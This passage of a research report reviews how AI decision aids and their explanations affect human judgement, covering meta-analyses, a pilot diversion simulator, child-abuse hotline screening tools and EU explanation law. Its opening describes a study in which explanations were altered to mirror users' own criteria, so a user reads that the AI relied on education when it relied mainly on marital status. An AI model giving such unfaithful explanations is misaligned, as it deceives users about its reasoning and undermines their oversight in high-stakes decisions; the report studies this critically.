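Suppose the AI bases an income prediction 80% on marital status and 20% on education, while the participant bases hers 10% on marital status and 90% on education. With α at 0.75, the explanation gives marital status a weight of 27.5% and education 72.5%. She reads that the AI relied mainly on education, as she does, although it actually relied mainly on marital status.

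People agreed with the AI significantly more on incomes once α reached 0.75. On dating, even an α of 0.25 raised agreement. On reoffending, agreement didn't change significantly, but trust and satisfaction rose. People may be more careful when a decision could affect someone's freedom, though the online participants' answers couldn't send anyone to prison. Higher trust might also affect their decisions later, which a short experiment can't show. Yang and colleagues add that the adjustment made participants more alike in how easily the advice swayed them.

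These explanations showed weighted criteria rather than prose. But a language model that has read a user's earlier notes could probably write reasons in her style without anyone first working out her criteria. Cognitive alignment would rule out such imitation by changing the system's reasoning too, whereas Yang and colleagues changed only its explanations.

When the researchers revealed what they had done, 71.8% of participants objected to such adjustments in high-stakes settings, and 95.2% said that users in those settings should be told about them. A notice would make users more cautious, but they would also need the original explanation, with marital status at 80%, to know what the AI had relied on.

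## Why explained recommendations often add little, and what was tried with airline pilots

Explanations added two or three points to doctors' accuracy in some experiments and nothing measurable in others. A single study of a few dozen people can overstate or understate the effect. Meta-analyses give a steadier estimate by pooling many experiments, but they combine very different tasks.

### What the pooled experiments found

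In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

The researchers used Hedges' *g* to put results from different tasks on one scale. It divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation of the scores. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

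People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23). On that test, they would score 6.4 points above the unaided person and 2.3 points below the better of the two. The loss came from tasks in which people chose between options or estimated a number. The 34 comparisons in which people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain that could be due to chance.

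Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to both. That goes a little far, because this part of the analysis mostly compares different experiments with one another. If the experiments with explanations also tended to have harder tasks, the comparison could miss a small benefit.

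Two other meta-analyses reached similar conclusions. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that people did better with explained AI than unaided, but no better than with the AI's predictions alone. Haag (2024), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, found that explained AI improved people's performance on classification tasks, but that the explanations were not the main reason. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled comparisons with unaided people for 4,589 participants. Such comparisons can't by themselves separate the value of the explanation from the value of the advice.

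The newest analysis is slightly more favorable to explanations. For *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents found 420 papers on generative AI, such as language models, read them and extracted the numbers. The overall pattern hardly changed. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). This time, however, the gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI explained itself.

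The researchers call that finding exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments separately and did not correct for the number of tests. The AI systems that gave explanations may also have given better answers, as GPT-4 did when radiologists saw its step-by-step reasoning. And the researchers checked only about 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

These averages leave out much of what matters in a high-stakes job. The 2024 analysis included some experiments on doctors and others on students and online workers, but it warns that laboratory set-ups may not resemble how people use AI in practice. Many of the experiments scored only overall accuracy, so a missed heart attack counted the same as an unnecessary ambulance. In the 2026 analysis, online workers gained less from AI than other participants did, so their results may not hold for surgeons.

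### What an explanation could add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, suggest why the average effect is so small. They build on the point Guo, Wu and colleagues made about reliance, that an explanation gives an ideal chooser no new information. How much it can help a real person therefore depends on how much that person has missed.

To measure this, the researchers ask how well the ideal chooser would do with different information. Three scores matter:

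- *R*₀, the score of a chooser who knows only how common each outcome is
- *R*ₕ, the score of a chooser who sees only the decisions a person made without the explanation
- *R*ₓ, the score of a chooser who sees everything about the case

Anyone studying the cases could gain at most *R*ₓ − *R*₀. The person has not yet captured *R*ₓ − *R*ₕ of that gain, so an explanation can add at most that much.

Suppose half of the dispatcher's calls are heart attacks. Someone who ignored the calls and always sent the advanced crew would be right 50% of the time. Someone who made perfect use of the information in the calls would be right 90% of the time, so that information can add up to 40 percentage points. The dispatcher sees the aid's recommendation but no explanation. An ideal chooser who saw only her decisions could be right 82% of the time. Her decisions therefore already capture 32 of the 40 points,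 and an explanation could add at most 8.

The method also shows where those 8 points would come from. Suppose the ideal chooser saw her decisions and the explanation, but not the calls, and scored 84%. The information in the explanation itself would then account for 2 of the points. She could gain the other 6 only if the explanation led her to notice something in the calls that she had missed.

### Fake reviews and beer reviews

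Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier studies. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, and in the other, whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The table shows how much each explanation changed people's accuracy compared with no explanation.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Heat map over the words | +10 |
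| | Two similar reviews | +8 |
| | Heat map over random words | +7 |
| Book reviews | Four kinds, including explanations by experts | 0 to +1 |
| Beer reviews | The same four kinds | −2 to 0 |

People are poor at spotting deceptive reviews. Their decisions captured only about a fifth of the gain available from the text, which left plenty of room for help. But most people can already tell whether a reviewer liked a beer, and nearly all the explanations in that study contained no useful information beyond people's own decisions. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the disappointing result before the experiment. They advise researchers to test people without explanations first, then choose the explanation that supplies most of the information those people miss.

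The result for the random heat map does not fit this account well. Randomly highlighted words give no information about a review, yet they raised accuracy by 7 points, and the uncertainty range for that figure overlaps with the range for the real heat map. The random colours may have made people read more carefully. They may also have made the AI look more competent, so that people followed it more often. That would raise their scores if the AI was better than they were at spotting fakes. In either case, most of the 10 points from the real heat map may have little to do with which words it marked.

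An explanation can also contain the answer without its reader finding it. In another test, Guo and colleagues trained two language models, one with toxic comments in its training data and one without. A judge then saw a list of one model's internal features and had to decide whether that model was the one trained on toxic comments. Three features held nearly all the useful information, but they improved the judge's accuracy by only 2 points, and five features improved it by 4. The judge was a language model standing in for a person, so the results are only weak evidence about human auditors.

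### Reading and checking

Many people barely read explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked online participants to predict which university students would drop out. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and answered again. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test missed it.

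The researchers concede that they hid the instruction too well. They put it in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first answer, so participants had little reason to read on. People generally spent about half as long on their second answer when the AI agreed with their first. The dermatologists similarly looked less closely at images when they agreed with the AI.

Although they skimmed, the advice raised their accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%, just below the AI's own 73%. Participants, who had no deadline, took roughly four times as long over their second answer when given a written explanation as when given none.

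Zhang's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, describes an experiment in which 200 people read short biographies and guessed each person's profession with an AI's help. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong advice about easy biographies. The benefit shrank as the biographies got harder, and for the hardest ones explanations tended to make matters worse. People need some idea of the answer before they can use an explanation to confirm or reject the advice, because otherwise they have nothing to compare it with.

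Practice did not reduce overreliance either. In a smaller experiment with 47 people, it grew as participants worked through 50 biographies, even among those who did so in ten short sessions at times they chose, so fatigue is probably not the whole reason.

### Making people think first

If people skim explanations, a designer can change the order of work so that users have to think before accepting an aid's advice. This is called cognitive forcing. The aid might make users enter their own answer before it shows its recommendation, or simply make them wait.

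In the best-known test, which Zhang and Spillner et al. both discuss, Buçinca et al. (2021) had people make decisions about nutrition. Three forcing designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people liked them less. Spillner et al. also cite two studies in which users gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Green and Chen found that this improved the joint performance of people and AI, while Fogliato et al. found that it made people less likely to agree with the AI.

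Agreeing with an aid less often helps only if people reject its right advice less often than its wrong advice. In the original hundred cases, the dispatcher and the aid disagreed 25 times, and the aid was right in 15 of those. Suppose she follows the aid in 13 of the 15 cases where it is right and in 8 of the 10 where it is wrong, for a total of 85 correct decisions. A forcing design then makes her more sceptical, and she follows the aid in 11 of the 15 and 5 of the 10. Her overreliance has dropped by more than a third, but her total has risen only to 86, and she has had to enter her own answer a hundred times to get that one extra correct decision. The extra step may still be worthwhile if the errors it prevents are the worst ones.

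### Evidence without a verdict

Miller's proposal, evaluative AI, makes no recommendation. The user names the possibilities she is considering or asks the system to suggest some. The system then gives her the evidence for and against each, and she makes the choice.

The dispatcher might enter "heart attack" and "food poisoning". The aid could then show that the caller's age and sweating point towards a heart attack, and that two other people at the same dinner are also ill, without indicating which cause is more likely. People stop reading ordinary explanations when the recommendation agrees with them, but this aid would show the dispatcher evidence against her own idea even in those cases. She could still dwell on the evidence she likes, though, and she might never enter the right possibility.

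When Zhang finished the thesis in 2024, Miller's idea was still a proposal that nobody had built or tested. The nearest evidence in the medical studies comes from the system that gave doctors contrasting explanations to choose between. It was one of only two systems that helped doctors reject wrong advice.

Another design avoids the limit that Guo and colleagues describe. Zhang cites researchers who rebuilt a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The new version suggested laboratory tests that would make the diagnosis less uncertain, rather than indicating whether a patient had sepsis. Unlike an explanation, a test result adds information that neither the doctor nor the system had.

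### Choosing where to land

Zhang's main case is the diversion, when an aircraft can't reach its planned destination and has to land somewhere else. This can happen because a passenger is seriously ill, a system has failed, or the weather at the destination has worsened. The pilots then have to compare nearby airports on fuel, runway length, wind, weather and many other factors.

Zhang interviewed four professional pilots, who worried less about not understanding how an AI works than about its judgement in unusual situations, when pilots may have to depart from standard procedures. Eight pilots then discussed two mock-ups, one that recommended airports and one that only pointed out possible problems at each airport. They said they would not trust an AI blindly, but they were also unwilling to check every recommendation for errors during an emergency.

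Zhang explains the apparent contradiction between those two demands by arguing that a finished recommendation gives the pilot a second task. The pilot still has to understand the situation, and must now also work backwards from the suggested airport to see whether it makes sense. Pilots also start thinking about diversions long before they need one, tracking conditions during normal flights so that they always have a backup plan. An aid that appears only in an emergency doesn't help with most of this work.

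To test the alternative, Zhang built four versions of a diversion aid:

- One recommended airports once an emergency had begun.
- One gave hints throughout the flight about problems at nearby airports, such as a storm on the route, and adjusted them in an emergency, but never recommended an airport.
- One gave hints during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.
- One simply listed the airports and their data, with no AI.

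Thirty-two professional pilots each used one version in three flight-simulator scenarios. The third scenario contained a trap. The AI rated Hanover as the best airport but did not take into account the heavy traffic there.

Significantly more pilots chose Hanover with the recommendation-only version than with the plain list. Pilots who had received hints during the flight were more likely to avoid Hanover, even if they then got the same kind of recommendation. This suggests that a recommendation does less harm to a pilot who has already thought about her options.

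Pilots who received the hints still chose Hanover more often than those who had only the list. When something interrupted the move from normal flight to emergency, they tended to revert to checking the AI's assessment instead of continuing with their own.

Pilots did not decide faster with recommendations than with hints, because they used the time they saved to review the recommended airport. But in the second scenario, they decided faster when they had both. They already had a plan, the recommendation confirmed it, and they went ahead. This is efficient if the plan is good, but agreement would equally speed up a bad plan.

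All the pilots who commented on the hints liked them. Opinions on recommendations were divided, and some pilots feared that recommendations would take them out of the decision. Pilots even praised the plain list, because the hardest part of a diversion is collecting information from several places. A good table of airports may therefore give pilots much of the benefit without the AI's mistakes.

### How far the pilot study goes

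With 32 pilots split across four versions, each version had only about eight, so one or two people could change the results. The clearest evidence on overreliance also comes from a single scenario, which Zhang designed so that the AI would be wrong. It shows which version is safest when the AI misses something important, but not which would produce the best landings over a year in which the AI was usually right. The plain list did best at Hanover partly because it gave no advice that could be wrong.

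The thesis proposes going further than the tested versions by letting pilots change the criteria, hide or add airports, and ask for a recommendation only at the end, as a cross-check. Zhang acknowledges taking "a highly positive view of human expertise", and an aid that follows the pilot's reasoning will also follow the pilot's mistakes. Zhang leaves open which decisions suit this kind of support, and thinks plain recommendations may work well for easy ones.

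Diversions are unusual because the pilot may have hours to prepare before anything goes wrong. A dispatcher, by contrast, can't think about a caller before the phone rings, but an aid could still help her between calls. For instance, it could show which crews are free and how long each would take to return, so that she has less to work out when a call comes.

### The case for a plain recommendation

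All these designs try to keep the person thinking, which may be the wrong aim if the machine is much more accurate than she is. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that where AI is already stronger at a decision whose outcome can be scored, people have repeatedly made the result worse unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration to prevent this.

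Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with one study that used the same set-up for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. But a much more accurate aid is hard to improve on, simply because it leaves few errors to correct. Suppose an aid gets 95 of 100 calls right and the dispatcher gets 70, and she is right in only 2 of the 29 cases where they disagree. If she correctly overrules the aid in both of those cases but wrongly overrules it in three others, the total drops to 94, one fewer than if she had always followed the aid.

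Supporters of plain recommendations can also argue that explanations are a poor way to establish that a system performs well. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes that experts test and certify a system's performance instead of explaining its outputs afterwards. People could then rely on a certified aid because of its record, as they do with a thermometer.

This argument is strong when the cases on record resemble future ones and all errors do about the same harm, but neither condition is safe to assume. The two calls that only the dispatcher got right might have been heart attacks, and the three she got wrong might have been unnecessary trips, in which case 94 is a better result than 95. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that it may be worth keeping people involved if they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average.

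The argument also supports going further than a plain recommendation. If people lower the score whenever they overrule the machine, it follows that they should not be allowed to overrule it, but then the machine is no longer a decision aid. A less drastic option is to let the machine decide the cases it handles well and people decide the rest. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis, experiments that divided the work this way had better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. Those results are also exploratory, and the 2024 analysis found only three such experiments.

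Where the person keeps the final say, the Hanover scenario suggests a narrower rule, that the person should follow the aid unless they know something it doesn't take into account. A pilot who knew that the system ignored traffic would have had a specific reason to reject its advice. For that, she would have needed only a list, learnt before the flight, of what the system leaves out, not an explanation of why it chose Hanover.

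## Screening reports of child abuse in Allegheny County

Call screeners at the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, know that their aid uses little of what a caller tells them. The pilots who considered Hanover needed to know about a similar gap in their aid, which ignored traffic.

The hotline records about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). A screener takes a call from someone such as a teacher or relative, looks the family up in county databases, and recommends whether to send an investigator. A supervisor makes the final decision. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues watched two supervisors make 14 of these decisions in an hour and a half (*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, 2022). If the supervisor sends nobody, a child may stay in danger, but an unnecessary investigation intrudes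 on the family and can frighten the children.

### What goes into the score

Since August 2016, screeners and supervisors have also had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Its first version drew on county records about everyone named in a report, including earlier contact with child welfare, criminal history, mental health treatment and public assistance (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*).

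The screening tool contained two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county didn't investigate. The other predicted whether the county would remove the child from home within two years if it did investigate. Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw only the highest score. If one child scored 1 and 15 and another scored 10 and 3, the screener saw 15.

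Scores of 15 or more counted as high risk. A removal score of 18 or more made an investigation "mandatory", though a supervisor could override this if they documented their reasons. The screen showed the score or the notice of a mandatory investigation, with no explanation of either.

In November 2018 the county introduced a second version of the tool, which dropped public assistance data and added birth records. That year the developers also added the broad type of allegation, such as "Neglect", because workers had asked for it, but the tool still doesn't use the details of the call.

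### Danger now and removal later

Screeners mainly want to know whether the child is safe now, which the score doesn't predict. A supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues about teenagers who got high scores because of their records, though their only reported problem was missing school. In another case, the tool had no record of a relative's visit and gave a low score, but workers sent an investigator because the caller had described worrying behaviour by that relative.

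Both kinds of score may have been right. The teenagers' histories may well have made a later removal more likely, and most children with records like the other child's may have been in little danger. But the workers had to decide whether to send someone in response to the report, which is a different question from whether the child would later be removed. Comparing their decisions with the score therefore can't by itself show overreliance or underreliance. A supervisor who sends nobody to a truant's home may be right even if the county removes the child eighteen months later for something else.

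Removal is also the agency's own decision. A model trained on past removals learns what caseworkers did as well as what happened to children.

The county's argument for looking further ahead is that neglect can build up over several calls, none of which sounds urgent. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, calculate that in California, most children with a first confirmed case of abuse or neglect had an earlier report that nobody investigated. Some of the Allegheny workers accepted that a long-term prediction could complement their judgement, but they didn't know how to combine the two. Others thought it had no place in a screening decision.

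### Guessing at the reasons

Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in 2021, five years after the tool's launch. Most knew very little about how it worked. The county had published technical documents, but it told workers little so that they couldn't manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted.

The workers learned what they could about the tool on their own. They made informal bets on what a score would be and discussed surprising scores with each other. Some ran the tool without one family member, then again with that person included, and compared the results.

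They learned a lot from this, but some of it was wrong. They correctly believed that repeated reports and younger children raised the score. They also believed that larger families scored higher, but having more children lowered the score, sometimes only slightly, depending on the children's ages. One screener told the researchers that the allegation made no difference to the score, then added new allegations to a case and watched its score rise. A supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change to the inputs, and a few workers came to see the tool as unreliable.

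The secrecy didn't fully prevent manipulation either. One worker admitted holding back when entering types of allegation that might push the score up unfairly.

Workers sometimes followed the score without believing it, which an outside researcher who saw only their decisions might have mistaken for trust. They knew that an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often they overrode mandatory investigations, and some felt pressure to keep overrides down. A supervisor described helping screeners with cases that had a high score but no present safety concern, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

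### When the scores were wrong

For roughly the first year and a half, some scores were miscalculated because database queries wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's history. The scores shown to workers could be too low or too high, though they were usually close. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen and decided.

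Workers responded to the tool by changing which reports they chose for investigation. The county still investigated about 45% of reports overall. Among reports that belonged in the mandatory group, the share investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards.

Workers didn't follow the scores blindly, though. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports they looked into, compared with 15% of the others.

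Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports flagged as mandatory and 57% of those flagged by mistake. When scores were below the top of the scale, they treated reports with overestimated scores much like correctly scored ones.

These results don't show that anyone noticed an error. A screener who paid little attention to the score and read the file would have investigated the more serious cases anyway, including many whose scores were too low. That is still useful protection, but it depended on workers being able to open the original records, where the history was correct, and on their experience of judging cases without a score. By the time of Kawakami and colleagues' interviews, four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool.

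De-Arteaga and colleagues considered whether an explanation would have helped. If the screen had listed the inputs, someone might have spotted the false zeros. But workers might also have trusted the list, stopped opening the records, and missed more of the children whose risk the tool understated. Nobody has tested which would have happened.

### Black and white children

Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions with a policy the county has never adopted, in which the tool alone would decide and every score of 15 or more would lead to an investigation. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 20 percentage points under that policy and 9 points when workers made decisions using the tool.

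In April 2022 the county sent the researchers corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The table gives the new shares of children in reports that the county investigated or would have investigated. It leaves out reports on which workers had no choice.

| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
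|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The tool-only policy would also have investigated more children of both races, about 59% of them compared with 47% under the workers' decisions, which tends to widen a gap measured in percentage points. But the gap is still larger under the tool alone when measured as a ratio. Black children would have been 36% more likely than white children to be investigated, compared with 16% more likely under the workers' decisions. In the original data, the workers' decisions had the smaller gap whichever cut-off the researchers chose for the tool.

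The title of Cheng and colleagues' paper could still mislead readers. Workers reduced the disparity compared with what would have happened if decisions had followed the tool alone, but it hardly changed from the period before the tool was introduced.

Rittenhouse (2026) instead studied how the tool affected workers' decisions, and reported that it reduced racial disparities in both screening and removals from home. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, because workers using the tool could be more even-handed than either the tool or the workers alone. But researchers disagree about the size of the tool's effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in disparities. The table shows a small change, but it simply compares two periods, so the change could easily have other causes.

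It is even less clear whether the tool or the workers are more accurate. The tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate in the original data and 2 points less accurate in the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion from either figure. Their measure counts an investigation as correct if the county later removes the child or someone soon reports the child again. Investigating a family makes a removal more likely, so a decision to investigate becomes more likely to count as correct simply because the investigation took place.

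A smaller gap between groups isn't necessarily fairer. If children in one group face more danger, investigating both groups equally often could leave some of those children unprotected. Critics quoted in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) object that authorities already watch some families more closely and that the tool's scores reflect this extra scrutiny.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

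Grimon and Mills tested a similar tool, made by some of the same designers, in a large Colorado county. It also gave scores from 1 to 20, based on the chance of removal from home within two years. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Each household was randomly assigned to have its score either visible to or hidden from the team reviewing the report. The teams, which had about five social workers each, consulted the score in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

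The researchers measured harm using hospital records, so the measure didn't depend on the agency's decisions. It combined six counts, including urgent admissions, injuries and drug-related visits, starting 30 days after the report. Harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose teams had the tool (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the others. Injury admissions fell by 21%, but this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068).

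This is the best evidence in any of the cases so far that a decision aid improved real outcomes, but it isn't strong. The researchers chose the six counts in advance but not the way of combining them, and none of the six fell significantly on its own. In an earlier abstract, Grimon and Mills reported a 29% fall in injuries. The tool's developer also leads the research programme that includes the trial.

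The share of children the workers investigated was nearly the same at every score, with or without the tool, so they weren't simply investigating those with the highest scores. The total number of investigations was also nearly the same. Yet the workers chose better with the tool. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it hadn't.

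Even an accurate high score isn't always a reason for another visit. Thirty per cent of the children with a score of 20 had had an investigation in the previous year, and the agency might gain more by visiting a child with a lower score whose situation had just changed. With the tool, the teams' notes referred more often to what was new or urgent. They may also have referred more often to who else was in the family, but the evidence for this is weaker. Grimon and Mills suggest that a quick summary of the family's past left workers more time to think about the present call. This fits the finding that the benefit was concentrated in complicated cases. But Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any number would have reminded workers to consider the family's history.

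The Colorado workers got no explanation of individual scores either, but they knew what information went into the score and that it left out the current allegation. At the end of the trial, supervisors still remembered that the score summarised only the past. This knowledge is close to the list of omissions that would have helped at Hanover. We can't tell from the trial how much it contributed, because every team had the same training and also benefited from discussing each case together.

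The results on disparities are much less certain. Harm appeared to decrease most among Black, Hispanic and low-income children and among girls, but the narrowing of the gaps wasn't statistically significant. An earlier draft reported a highly significant result because of an error in the statistical software.

Without the tool, workers were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children when both had below-average scores. With it, they investigated both groups at similar rates. Only 170 of the children were Black, and some of the groups compared may have had as few as 23 children, so the true change could be far smaller.

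Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Hispanic and low-income children would have faced significantly more investigations than when workers decided without the tool. Even under assumptions that favoured the tool, letting it decide alone wouldn't clearly have protected children better than letting workers decide with its help.

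### What discretion lets in

The Allegheny workers reduced the tool's racial disparity by using facts it lacked or weighted badly. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker who disregarded a parent's prison record from ten years earlier because it had no bearing on the present. Others discounted a string of reports that they attributed to parents fighting over custody. If official records count more heavily against Black families, such corrections will narrow the gap even if workers aren't thinking about race. The workers also made many choices that widened it. In the original data, 15.9% of all Black children got an investigation that the tool alone would not have ordered, and 17.6% of all white children did not get one that it would have ordered.

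The same freedom can also let people act on prejudice. In the Colorado trial, workers without the tool investigated Black children nearly twice as often as others, even after the researchers accounted for the children's scores. Cheng and colleagues cite Albright's study of bail decisions, in which judges' departures from a risk tool's recommendations left a wider racial gap than either the recommendations or the judges' earlier decisions. People can also accept discriminatory advice unchanged, which is one concern behind Europe's rules on human oversight.

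An observer may be unable to tell a screener's knowledge from her prejudice. If she concludes that a father is reporting his former wife out of spite, she may be right, or she may distrust fathers. His report may be true in either case. Kawakami and colleagues recorded how workers reached such judgements but did not measure how often they were correct. An agency could start to measure this by tracking what happened to children after workers overrode a high score, and comparing the outcomes for Black and white children. Training the tool to agree with its users would remove much of the information needed for this check. It would also copy any bias the users had, as in the example of the medic who favours her own unit.

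### Official reviews and later use

*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes that Allegheny County commissioned an ethical analysis before the launch and an independent evaluation afterwards. According to Cheng and colleagues, the evaluation, published in 2019, found that accuracy had improved for children whom the county investigated and might have declined slightly for the others. It also found that the racial gap had narrowed in investigations but had possibly widened in accuracy.

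By 2021, 26 American states had considered predictive tools for child welfare. Oregon dropped its tool in 2022, but Grimon and Mills report in the 2026 version of their paper that more agencies have adopted the Colorado tool since the trial. There is still federal interest in such tools. According to FREOPP, a think tank, the Administration for Children and Families acknowledged in a 2026 brief that agencies can overlook warning signs spread across several earlier reports.

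Cheng and colleagues' figures on disparity and De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures on miscalculated scores all come from the first version of the Allegheny tool. The second version, still in use when Cheng and colleagues published their study in 2022, takes some account of the allegation in its scores. The earlier figures can't show whether screeners are as ready to overrule these scores.

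## European rules on explanation and oversight, tested on hiring and lending

Allegheny County decided for itself how much to tell its screeners about the score and when supervisors could overrule it. The European Union is turning such choices into legal duties for decision aids used in hiring and lending. Its laws require that information be provided to the people who work with these systems and to rejected applicants.

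### What the law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers the use of personal data. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that help choose job applicants or judge whether someone will repay a loan. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is the "provider", and the bank or employer that uses it is the "deployer".

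| Provision | Who benefits | What it gives them |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer | Instructions covering the system's capabilities, accuracy and known risks, and enough transparency to interpret its output |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The people who oversee the system | The means to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | An explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements |
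| GDPR, Article 15 | The person affected | Meaningful information about the logic involved in an automated decision |

Article 14 also deals with automation bias, the only human bias it names. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, says providers must supply a system in a way that enables its overseers to remain aware that they may rely on it too much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of this bias. An employer who gives a recruiter thirty seconds per application makes overreliance likely, whatever the software company wrote in its instructions. Compliance will also be hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still difficult to set standards for when oversight is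 "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough.

The GDPR right applies mainly when a system decides without human involvement and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The right described on the European Commission's *Article 86* page also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme, has published an argument that this restriction may limit the new right's practical effect. The right could still matter to someone refused a loan by an officer who had consulted a score from such a system.

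Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as hiring and lending, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate.

### A refused phone contract

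The leading case on the GDPR right is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough.

The agency still had a duty to explain, even though it had only supplied a score. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes an earlier ruling from 2023. Under that ruling, the scoring itself counts as an automated decision if a company "draws strongly" on the score when it accepts or refuses a customer.

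Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her equal weight. The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which didn't fit the refusal. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain more. The agency went to court, arguing that the rest was a trade secret, and lost in 2019. But the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK challenged that decision in a Viennese court, which asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

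An expert appointed by the Viennese court had proposed that CK receive the data about her, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also proposed giving her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the agency had told her the truth.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard, but a company must still explain its system, however complex it is. The Viennese court could accept a counterfactual explanation, in which the agency tells CK how far different data about her would have changed the result.

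The words "actually applied" amount to a legal demand for faithful explanations. CK can't tell from an explanation whether it is faithful, and neither can the users Jacovi and Goldberg describe. The Court's answer on trade secrets partly solves this problem. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. A judge who has the formula can compare it with the explanation, even if CK never sees the formula. The Court also held that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which excluded access, as a general rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

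### What oversight assumes

The duties in Articles 13 and 14 depend on someone at the bank or employer. To prevent discrimination, that person must notice that a recommendation is unfair, be willing to overrule it, and then choose more fairly than the system did. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) write that existing policies often assume that oversight will automatically counteract an AI's bias.

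The Allegheny workers' decisions left a smaller racial gap than their tool would have produced alone. But Kaya and Bogers (2026) note in a study of hiring that researchers have rarely compared the fairness of people, AI systems, and people helped by AI.

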